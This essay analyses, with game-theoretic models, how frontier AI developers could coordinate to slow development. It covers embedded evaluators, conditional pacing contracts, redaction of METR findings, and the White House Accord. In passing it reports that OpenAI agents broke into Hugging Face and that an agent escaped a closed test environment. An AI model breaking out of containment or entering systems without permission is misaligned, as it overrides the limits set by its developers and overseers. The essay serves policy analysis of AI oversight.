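OpenAI could reply that it had moved first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the company had interrupted some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a closed test environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying that this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

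Those pauses probably interrupted OpenAI's work more than the six-week delay interrupted Anthropic's, but they are harder to interpret as an offer to cooperate. A developer that intended to race would also stop to repair a system that had just escaped its control. Anthropic's delay is more informative because the company said no incident had prompted it.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post observed that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic was now slowing itself. If so, Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest rival, and the delay would have shortened its lead by less than six weeks. Reciprocal restraint, in which one company slows down and this gives the other room to do the same, would look much the same from outside. But Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons for the delay, and did not describe it as a response to OpenAI.

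Even an exchange of this kind would be temporary. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who said after OpenAI's August delay that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause".

### Copying to win recruits

Amodei expects Anthropic's example to spread mainly through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which competition for staff, customers and good publicity leads other companies to copy responsible practices. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates do.

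If recruits do care about restraint, they raise the payoff from pacing alone and lower the payoff from racing alone. Suppose a developer that paces alone attracts staff worth 1 from its racing rival. Pacing alone then yields 1 instead of 0, and racing alone yields 7 instead of 8. The belief threshold falls from 71% to 57%. If the staff are worth more than 1.5, pacing becomes risk-dominant. No sponsor has to fund this, and the developer benefits while its rival is still racing, when it most needs the help.

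The evidence for the claim is thin, however. Amodei is describing his own company's influence from memory, and he names no practice, rival or dates in his account of the recruits. Companies also adopt safety practices after accidents, under pressure from governments or because their own staff want them. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators the same day Anthropic announced it, far too soon for rejected job offers to have played a part. A better test would compare when candidates began to mention a practice with when rivals adopted it, and include the practices that nobody copied.

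The reasons candidates give may not be reliable either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture and may cite a safety practice for that reason. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good, but a rival that discovered the mistake could drop the practice.

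Even if the mechanism works as Amodei describes, it is likely to favour practices that set a company back less than the recruits help it. A company can publish a safety policy or admit evaluators without falling behind, but if it delays a training run, it could lose the lead that attracts many other recruits. Rivals might also copy only as much of a practice as they need to satisfy candidates. And when people who care most about safety choose Anthropic, its rivals have fewer employees who would press them to slow down.

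Amodei also acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. Amodei adds in a footnote that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead and keep part of its influence over other companies' practices.

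## Letting rivals see each other's development

Rivals could not check whether Anthropic had delayed its training run. If developers could see each other's work, a developer that promised restraint but raced in secret would have an advantage only until the others noticed and responded.

Suppose the two developers play the version of the game in which racing against a pacer gets 12, and they play it every month, with a 90% chance each time of another month. While both pace, each gets 10 a month. If B races in secret, it gets 2 more each month until A notices. Then A races too, and B gets 5 less each month than if both had kept pacing, for as long as the race lasts. If A notices after one month, B gains 2 and can expect to lose 45. If A takes a year, B can expect to gain 14.4 and lose 14.1, a slight net gain. Secret racing therefore leaves B worse off only if A notices within 11 months, or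 within five if the chance of another month is only 80%.

In the original game, where racing against a pacer yields 8, B has no reason to cheat if it trusts A. But A may still fear that B will race, and quick detection limits what A can lose. Suppose the race has ten equal stages, and each developer either races throughout or paces until it sees the other racing. If developers take one stage to notice, a pacer facing a racer loses 0.5 instead of 5, and the belief threshold falls from 71% to about 10%. If they take five stages, the threshold is 42%. Pacing is risk-dominant as long as developers notice within six stages.

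Both calculations assume that the developers are level again once A responds, but a developer that raced in secret might keep its lead.

### How slow detection can be

Fudenberg and Koh include such a lead in an extension of their model, in which firms either race or keep to a rising safety threshold. In the extension, a firm's new capabilities earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival only when the firm deploys them, after a fixed lag, L. A firm that breaks away from joint pacing moves at full speed while its rival keeps to the safety speed, g. By the time the rival notices, the firm is ahead by (1 − g)L. The rival can race in response, but at equal speeds it never catches up.

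Their Proposition 4 gives the conditions under which joint pacing remains an equilibrium despite this temptation. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff of the basic model, pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium at every lag. If the hazard is constant and between the cutoffs, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a maximum lag. The firms sustain it by pacing as long as everything they have seen of each other is consistent with pacing, and racing forever otherwise.

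Take α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, with a constant hazard λ whenever the frontier is above the safety threshold. The cutoffs are again 0.5 and 1, and permanent pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of starting profits. From Fudenberg and Koh's formula, a firm that races in secret gets:

1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)]

The first term is what the firm would get if its rival never noticed. The rest is what the firm loses because the rival notices, and this loss shrinks as the lag grows. Pacing continues if the total is at most 0.4.

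| Hazard | Secret racer's payoff if noticed at once | If never noticed | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

The lags are in the model's own units of time, which aren't tied to months or years, so comparing the rows is more useful than reading the lags on their own. Pacing survives a lag about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, because a firm that races in secret exposes itself to disaster along with everyone else. A firm whose racing was never noticed would earn only 4% more than by pacing at a hazard of 0.9, but 19% more at 0.6. Detection therefore needs to be fastest when developers see only moderate danger.

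Both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. If B will race regardless, A can't make anyone safer by slowing down, because B's capabilities set the frontier. Transparency makes restraint possible, but two firms with a perfect view of each other could still both race, each correctly expecting the other to do so.

In the model, an AI system also does no harm and has no use until the firm deploys it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished system shortly before release could not have caught that incident because it arose much earlier in development. Undeployed systems also help build their successors, so a secret lead could keep growing after the rival responds. That would make cheating more attractive, and pacing would work only with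 a shorter lag.

### Knowing where a rival stands

Information about rivals can also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that differ in skill and choose a level of care from 0 to 1. Each team's score is its skill minus its level of care, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The chance that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the winner's level of care.

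Suppose two teams each have a skill drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each considers the other's victory no better than disaster. If neither team knows anybody's skill, including its own, both choose a care level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. If both know both skills, the leader takes only as much care as the size of its lead, because with any more, the other team could overtake it by being less careful. The average lead is one third, so disaster follows two thirds of the time. Disaster is most likely when the teams discover that they are almost level, and with a lead of 0.1, the chance is 90%.

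Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) study a similar trade-off in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They find that revealing capabilities gives rivals less reason to take risks if they learn they are far apart, but more if they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends partly on how decisive a small lead is. In Armstrong's model, even the smallest lead wins everything, so discovering that the race is close is especially harmful.

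These results are compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's because the players learn different things. Armstrong's teams learn how capable each team is, then choose their level of care once, without seeing the others' choices. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether their rivals are still pacing and can respond.

Seeing each other's conduct could also help Armstrong's teams if they were less hostile. Suppose each team values a safe victory by its rival half as much as its own, and the lead is again 0.1. The leader then chooses a care level of 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.2 and the laggard 0.1. If both took full care, they would get 1 and 0.5. The laggard would break an agreement to do so if it could cheat unseen, because cutting its care to just under 0.9 would let it win and get almost 0.9. But if the leader would notice and cut its own care before either finished, the laggard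 could expect only about 0.1 from cheating and would do better to keep the agreement. This would not work with the fully hostile teams, because a laggard that hates losing as much as disaster gains nothing when the leader wins safely.

In practice, a developer's position in the race is hard to separate from its conduct. A developer that publishes its benchmark scores every month reveals both how capable its models are and how fast they are improving. An outsider with access to the company could instead report whether it had kept to an agreed limit, without publishing the scores. Rivals would then know whether to keep to the limit themselves, but not how close the race was.

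### Evaluators inside the companies

Under Anthropic's September 2026 proposal, each frontier developer would admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally and asked governments to require its rivals to do the same. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He called it a "great idea", according to ABC News. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest embedded evaluators as a way for firms to shorten or eliminate the lag before rivals see their progress.

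Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Supervisors can demand documents and order a bank to change what it does. They keep most of what they see confidential, which works because the government can act on it without convincing anyone else. AI evaluators have no such powers, so rivals and governments have to rely largely on what the evaluators publish. On-site supervision can also fail. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades in 2012, even though federal examiners were working at the bank.

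Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members, who use company equipment and offices. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, though it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

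These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers saw much less than under the newer terms, so they had fewer secrets to reveal.

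OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes it as a pilot, and each assessor has a defined task:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms.
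- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess the company's monitoring.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of alignment during a six-week stay, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which specialises in the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

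Altman had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet the promise. He notes that OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and doesn't mention what Altman said in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

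The rules on publication are strict. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This gives readers some protection, since a refusal would itself be informative. But if an employee reported a secret training run in conversation, Apollo couldn't publish that on the employee's word alone.

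A rival deciding whether to pace would learn little from any of the four assessments. They concern the alignment of OpenAI's models and the quality of its safeguards, and none of them, as announced, measures how fast the company is advancing. A developer could pass all four while racing, or fail one while pacing because its monitoring was poor. METR's first assessment also covers only one training run, and a company could do its fastest work in another.

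The length of the pilots also matters, because if an assessor leaves after six weeks, nobody from outside can see what happens in the seventh. The lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model would then be the time until the next assessment, plus the time the evaluators need to publish their results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

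### What METR saw and what it could publish

One METR assessment does bear directly on a company's pace. METR's staff began work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and finished on 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, but the company let them use its models for free.

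METR saw far more than any rival could. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each, internal models' benchmark scores and forecasts for a future model. METR estimated that Anthropic's recent pace of progress was roughly double its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

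Readers can check only part of the reasoning. METR was allowed to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR was also allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

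The redactions matter more because the evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it. Even the public evidence is hard to interpret. METR's estimate is lower when it includes other developers' models, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A reader without the internal data is unlikely to be able to tell which is right.

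Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight. If the evidence shows how the company sped up its research, publishing it could help every rival do the same, and an exercise meant to support pacing could speed up the race. But Anthropic would also want to keep the evidence private if it cared only about its commercial position. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed without seeing the redacted passages.

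How much this weakens the assurance depends on how far rivals trust the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator always recognises genuine pacing, and a rival initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer is pacing. A favourable verdict is then enough to make the rival pace too if the evaluator would catch at least 60% of secret racers. If the rival started at 20%, the evaluator would have to catch at least 90%. Rivals can work out for themselves how easily a cheat could have gone undetected if the evidence is public. Otherwise, they have to judge from the evaluator's reputation, staff and access. Two and a half people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size.

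In this case METR told Anthropic's rivals that the company was speeding up rather than showing restraint, which could encourage them to hurry. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but that judgement about safety gives rivals no reason to expect a slower pace. The finding that Anthropic was speeding up may still help governments decide whether to intervene, and a company that allows unwelcome findings to be published makes any later favourable ones more believable.

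Governments have had trouble getting the evidence too. In late November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), refusing to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to subpoena the full report. A legislature or regulator could read it in confidence, much as bank supervisors read banks' records, and check METR's reasoning without passing Anthropic's methods to its competitors.

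Rivals could get a similar check if each named an evaluator it trusted to read the other's unredacted evidence and report only whether it supported the other's conclusions. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to apply one standard to both. But that access also means each company has to trust METR to keep the company's secrets from influencing what its rival learns.

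Verifying some promises takes much less evidence. For safety, Apollo recommends that evaluators test specific claims by the developer, and the method would suit pacing too. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, an evaluator would need to know when a new model became available and whether anyone used it for capabilities research in the following two weeks. It could read the usage logs and publish a yes or a no. OpenAI would then learn whether Anthropic had kept its word, but not how good the model was or how Anthropic had built it.

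## Conditional commitments and the order of joining

Once an outsider can report whether a developer has kept to a limit, its rivals can make their own restraint depend on that report. A *conditional commitment* is a promise that takes effect only if specified others act too, such as "I will pace if these others do". It lets a developer offer restraint without the risk of holding back alone.

### Signing instead of guessing

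Suppose A and B can each sign a contract that obliges both to pace, but only if both sign. If either refuses, both race.

| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 10, 10 | 5, 5 |
| A refuses | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Under the contract, nobody can end up pacing alone, so the payoff of 0 is no longer possible. Signing is *weakly dominant*, meaning it is never worse than refusing and is sometimes better. If B signs, A gets 10 by signing and 5 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 5 either way. A can therefore sign without any confidence in B, whereas without the contract it had to be 71% sure of B before it paced.

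All this assumes that signers will comply. In the stag hunt, the contract needs little enforcement, because a developer that expects its rival to comply gains nothing by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma version, where racing against a pacer has a payoff of 12, the table above stays the same, but each signer would gain 2 by cheating. A court, a regulator or quick retaliation would have to prevent that.

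If the rival might not comply, signing again carries some risk. A developer that will keep its own word gets 10 if its rival does too and 0 if it doesn't, so it should sign only if the rival is at least 50% likely to comply. A release clause limits that risk, much as quick detection does. If the clause lets the developer resume racing after the first of ten equal stages when the rival hasn't complied, a 9% chance of compliance is enough.

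Both sides have to be able to check the trigger, and it has to let them start together. If each developer promises to pace once the other has started, both will wait forever. A contract that takes effect on a fixed date after the last signature avoids this.

The contract also has to name the developers whose signatures it requires and prevent any of them from leaving without notice. An agreement among US states to elect the president by national popular vote has both features. Each member state promises its electors to the national winner, but only once the members hold 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide the election. A state may withdraw, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a presidential term has no effect on that election. A notice period would serve the same purpose for AI developers. A developer that knows in advance when a rival will leave can resume racing at the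 same time, so it never receives the payoff of 0.

### A bonus for signing a contract that fails

Signing is only weakly dominant, so nobody signing is still an equilibrium. If A expects B to refuse, A loses nothing by refusing too, and even a small cost could then keep A from signing. If lawyers and disclosures cost A 0.5, A should sign only if it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that B will.

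Crowdfunding sites address a similar problem with *assurance contracts*, which collect pledges and call them in only if the total reaches a set threshold. *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) proposes that the organiser also pay a bonus to everyone who pledged if the total falls short. Pledging can then be the better choice even for someone who expects the project to fail.

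Suppose a sponsor promises 1 to any developer that signs a pacing contract its rival refuses. After the 0.5 cost of signing, A gets 9.5 if B also signs and 5.5 if B refuses. A gets 5 by refusing in either case, so signing is now strictly better whatever B does. If both sign, the sponsor pays nothing. The earlier guarantee for a developer that paces alone had to exceed 5 to have the same effect, because it had to make up for a lost race, whereas this bonus only has to cover the cost of signing. A developer that signs just to collect the bonus does no harm, since its signature still binds it if B later signs.

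Laboratory evidence on refunds is encouraging but mixed. Robyn Dawes and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, gave each member of a group of seven $5 to keep or contribute. If enough people contributed, everyone received another $10, including those who had kept their money. Refunding contributions when too few people gave raised the contribution rate only slightly. When the rules instead made everyone pay once enough people had volunteered, about nine in ten contributed. People apparently worried less about wasting their money than about others profiting from it, or they hoped to profit from others' contributions. A pacing contract that requires every member to sign removes both motives, because nobody can benefit from the others' restraint without joining.

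Other experiments found larger benefits. Charles Bram Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes (1999) reported that refunds made groups more likely to reach a threshold, and that high thresholds discouraged contributions without a refund. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) found that early refund bonuses increased successful crowdfunding.

Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels (2021) had subjects with different costs and benefits negotiate contributions to a common project. Groups cooperated most when they negotiated a single commitment that applied equally to everyone, rather than a separate one for each member. A shared 60-day wait is a commitment of this kind.

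### Three developers in sequence

Add a third developer, C, and suppose each developer's payoff depends on the average behaviour of its two rivals:

| Rivals that pace | Payoff from pacing | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| One | 5 | 6.5 |
| Both | 10 | 8 |

A contract that requires all three signatures again makes signing weakly dominant, but it gives each developer a veto. A contract that takes effect with any two signatures avoids the veto. If only A and B sign, each gets 5, the same as in a three-way race, so they lose nothing by signing. C then gets 8 by staying out and 10 by joining, so it joins. If a single racer instead cut the signers' payoff to 3, two developers would regret having signed alone, and the contract should require all three signatures.

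When no contract is available, a sponsor may have to approach the developers one at a time. Ilya Segal (2003), in *Coordination and Discrimination in Contracting with Externalities*, studied what economists call "divide and conquer" offers. The sponsor offers the first developer enough to pace even if nobody else does, which here takes slightly more than 5. The second can count on the first, so it needs only slightly more than 1.5. The third can count on both and needs nothing. The total cost is about 6.5, compared with about 15 if all three got the first developer's terms.

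Eyal Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004) reaches a similar conclusion about workers whose efforts reinforce one another. The cheapest way for an employer to rule out every equilibrium in which somebody shirks is to pay identical workers differently. Winter's employer sees only whether the whole project succeeds, so it must pay the bonuses when the project succeeds. A sponsor that can see who is pacing could instead offer compensation of up to 5 to the first developer and 1.5 to the second, payable only if those after them fail to join. If all three pace, the sponsor owes nothing, and the developers have little reason to argue over who goes first.

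The order of joining matters when developers differ. If one developer would lose only 2 by pacing alone, perhaps because its customers value caution, a sponsor that starts with that developer needs to offer 3.5 in total.

Even without a sponsor, developers that join publicly and irrevocably can draw each other in. C will pace if A and B do. B knows this, so it has reason to join after A, and A knows that too. But A bears most of the risk that later developers won't follow. If each one follows with probability *r*, A expects 5*r* + 5*r*², which exceeds the 5 from a general race only if *r* is at least 62%. B needs *r* to be at least 30%, and C doesn't need to rely on anyone following because it joins last.

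Amodei's plan also has an order of joining. As he restates it, companies first admit embedded evaluators, then democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and then the United States seeks coordination with China. The first step carries little risk for participants, but the second could carry a lot if China never joined. Democracies would therefore find a limit easier to accept if it lapsed once their lead had shrunk by an agreed amount.

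### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty with a threshold of this kind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. It committed its members to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It would take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. It took effect on 1 January 1989, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

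The treaty also restricted trade with outsiders. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later had to stop importing products that contained them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these measures made joining self-reinforcing. An outsider lost little trade when few countries belonged, but lost more as others joined, until the remaining countries preferred to join. The entry threshold helped the first countries reach that point together.

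A version of the three-developer example shows how refusing to trade with outsiders and a two-signature contract work together. Suppose racing beside two pacers yields a payoff of 12, so that an outsider would stay out, and each member's refusal to trade lowers the outsider's payoff by 1.5. With two members, the outsider gets 9 by staying out and 10 by joining. With only one member, it gets 7 by staying out and 5 by joining. The refusal to trade therefore works only after two developers have joined, and a two-signature contract lets the first two join without loss.

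A rival explanation is that CFCs were cheap to replace. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone, mainly by preventing skin cancer. On those figures, the United States was better off cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it was not in a stag hunt. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the substitutes.

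Low costs better explain why the leading countries started than why others followed. China and India joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992 when the trade measures threatened its sales. Substitutes were also cheap partly because companies expected regulation. DuPont had largely shelved its search for them around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986.

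The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases also had an entry threshold, but it had no comparable trade measures. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Cutting carbon emissions also costs far more than replacing CFCs, so we can't use the comparison to decide between Barrett's explanation and its rival. Kyoto does show that an entry threshold alone is not enough to make countries join or stay.

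Frontier developers resemble Kyoto's members more than Montreal's in that they have no cheap substitute for more capable models, their main product. A pacing agreement could still borrow the entry rule, for instance by taking effect once developers with two thirds of all frontier training compute had signed. But it would have to offer members something outsiders couldn't get.

### Clauses that lower safeguards

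Several companies reserve the right in their safety frameworks to show less restraint if rivals don't join. This is the reverse of a conditional commitment, in which a company promises more restraint if rivals do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The wording may have changed since then, because Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

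Google DeepMind states in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a footnote much like OpenAI's clause. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic went further and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In his November essay, Amodei makes one promise without such a condition, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

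These clauses limit what a careful company can lose. A threat to defect if another company does can also deter defection where cheating would otherwise be advantageous. Any contract that takes effect only if others join implies the same threat.

However, a clause can also spread a defection that would otherwise have stayed isolated. In the five-developer example, each developer wants to keep pacing as long as three of its four rivals do, so the group can tolerate one defector. But if every developer has a clause that a single careless rival can trigger, and uses it, then after one defection the other four stop pacing too. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance per year of dropping its safeguards for reasons of its own. The chance that at least one does is 23%, while the chance that two or more do is 2.3%, so the clauses would make a general collapse ten times as likely.

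A test of overall risk may not stop developers from relaxing their safeguards one after another. Suppose one of five developers is careless and creates a 10% risk of disaster, and each of the other four would add 2 percentage points by relaxing its own safeguards. Each could reasonably call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk to about 18%. A mistaken suspicion can also start this spread, since a developer that relaxes its safeguards in error gives the next one a real reason to follow.

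OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, and public notice would give rivals and governments time to object. A better clause would let a developer relax its safeguards only after several rivals had relaxed theirs, and would restore them automatically once the rivals did the same. It could also limit the change to the areas where those rivals had relaxed theirs.

### Penalties for those who pledge

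Only a company that has made a pledge can invoke a clause in it, and that company may instead break the pledge without giving a reason. Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira (2022) studied penalties for broken pledges in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They again modeled a race in which teams copy the successful ones.

If a regulator in the model punishes all risky development, it also suppresses races in which taking risks would have benefited society. Han and colleagues instead let teams choose between acting independently and entering a binding agreement to develop safely. Peers or an institution then penalize only the teams that break an agreement. This arrangement produced good outcomes in all the short races they considered.

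The result depends on the penalty, because without it teams could gain by pledging safety and then racing, so others would copy them. Teams in the model also have a fair chance of punishing a breach in time, which real rivals may not have if the breach itself wins the race.

### What the companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general, so the accord's name doesn't refer only to systems more capable than people.

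The Accord calls for four layers of controls at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the teams' and auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

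The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The signed text, as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but commits the companies to the steps whether or not the law requires them. The Accord is therefore an unconditional promise, with no trigger, no minimum number of members and no rule about leaving. An unconditional promise is acceptable for internal audits, because a company loses little by auditing itself when its rivals don't.

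The Accord doesn't limit anyone's pace. A developer could set up all four layers and still race, so its signature gives rivals little reason to expect restraint. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products the same day. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

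The Accord's main strength is its membership. Meta and Nvidia signed, though Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed new AI rules. According to Barrett's work on treaties, countries can often choose between a shallow agreement that nearly everyone joins and a demanding one that few join. The White House got a shallow agreement, which may be why both companies signed. Regular meetings could help the companies reach a more demanding agreement, but the Accord doesn't penalise a company that stops attending.

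### A standards body without a regulator

Three of the signatories want a more formal institution. Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body in a July essay, and the proposal prompted talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on one. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

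The new authority would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises US brokerage firms. It would support outside testing of AI models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the authority would also work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the government's AI testing centre.

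The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang objected, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. FINRA's power comes from federal backing, which the new authority would lack. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. A broker expelled from FINRA loses its business, while an AI company that left the new authority would lose only its membership. Stan notes that the plan's enforcement powers remain undefined.

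Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to fix what they find. OpenAI supports a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require outside evaluators. Large customers and insurers could apply some pressure sooner by dealing only with certified developers. Membership would then become more valuable as more customers and insurers required it, much as it did in Barrett's account of the Montreal Protocol.

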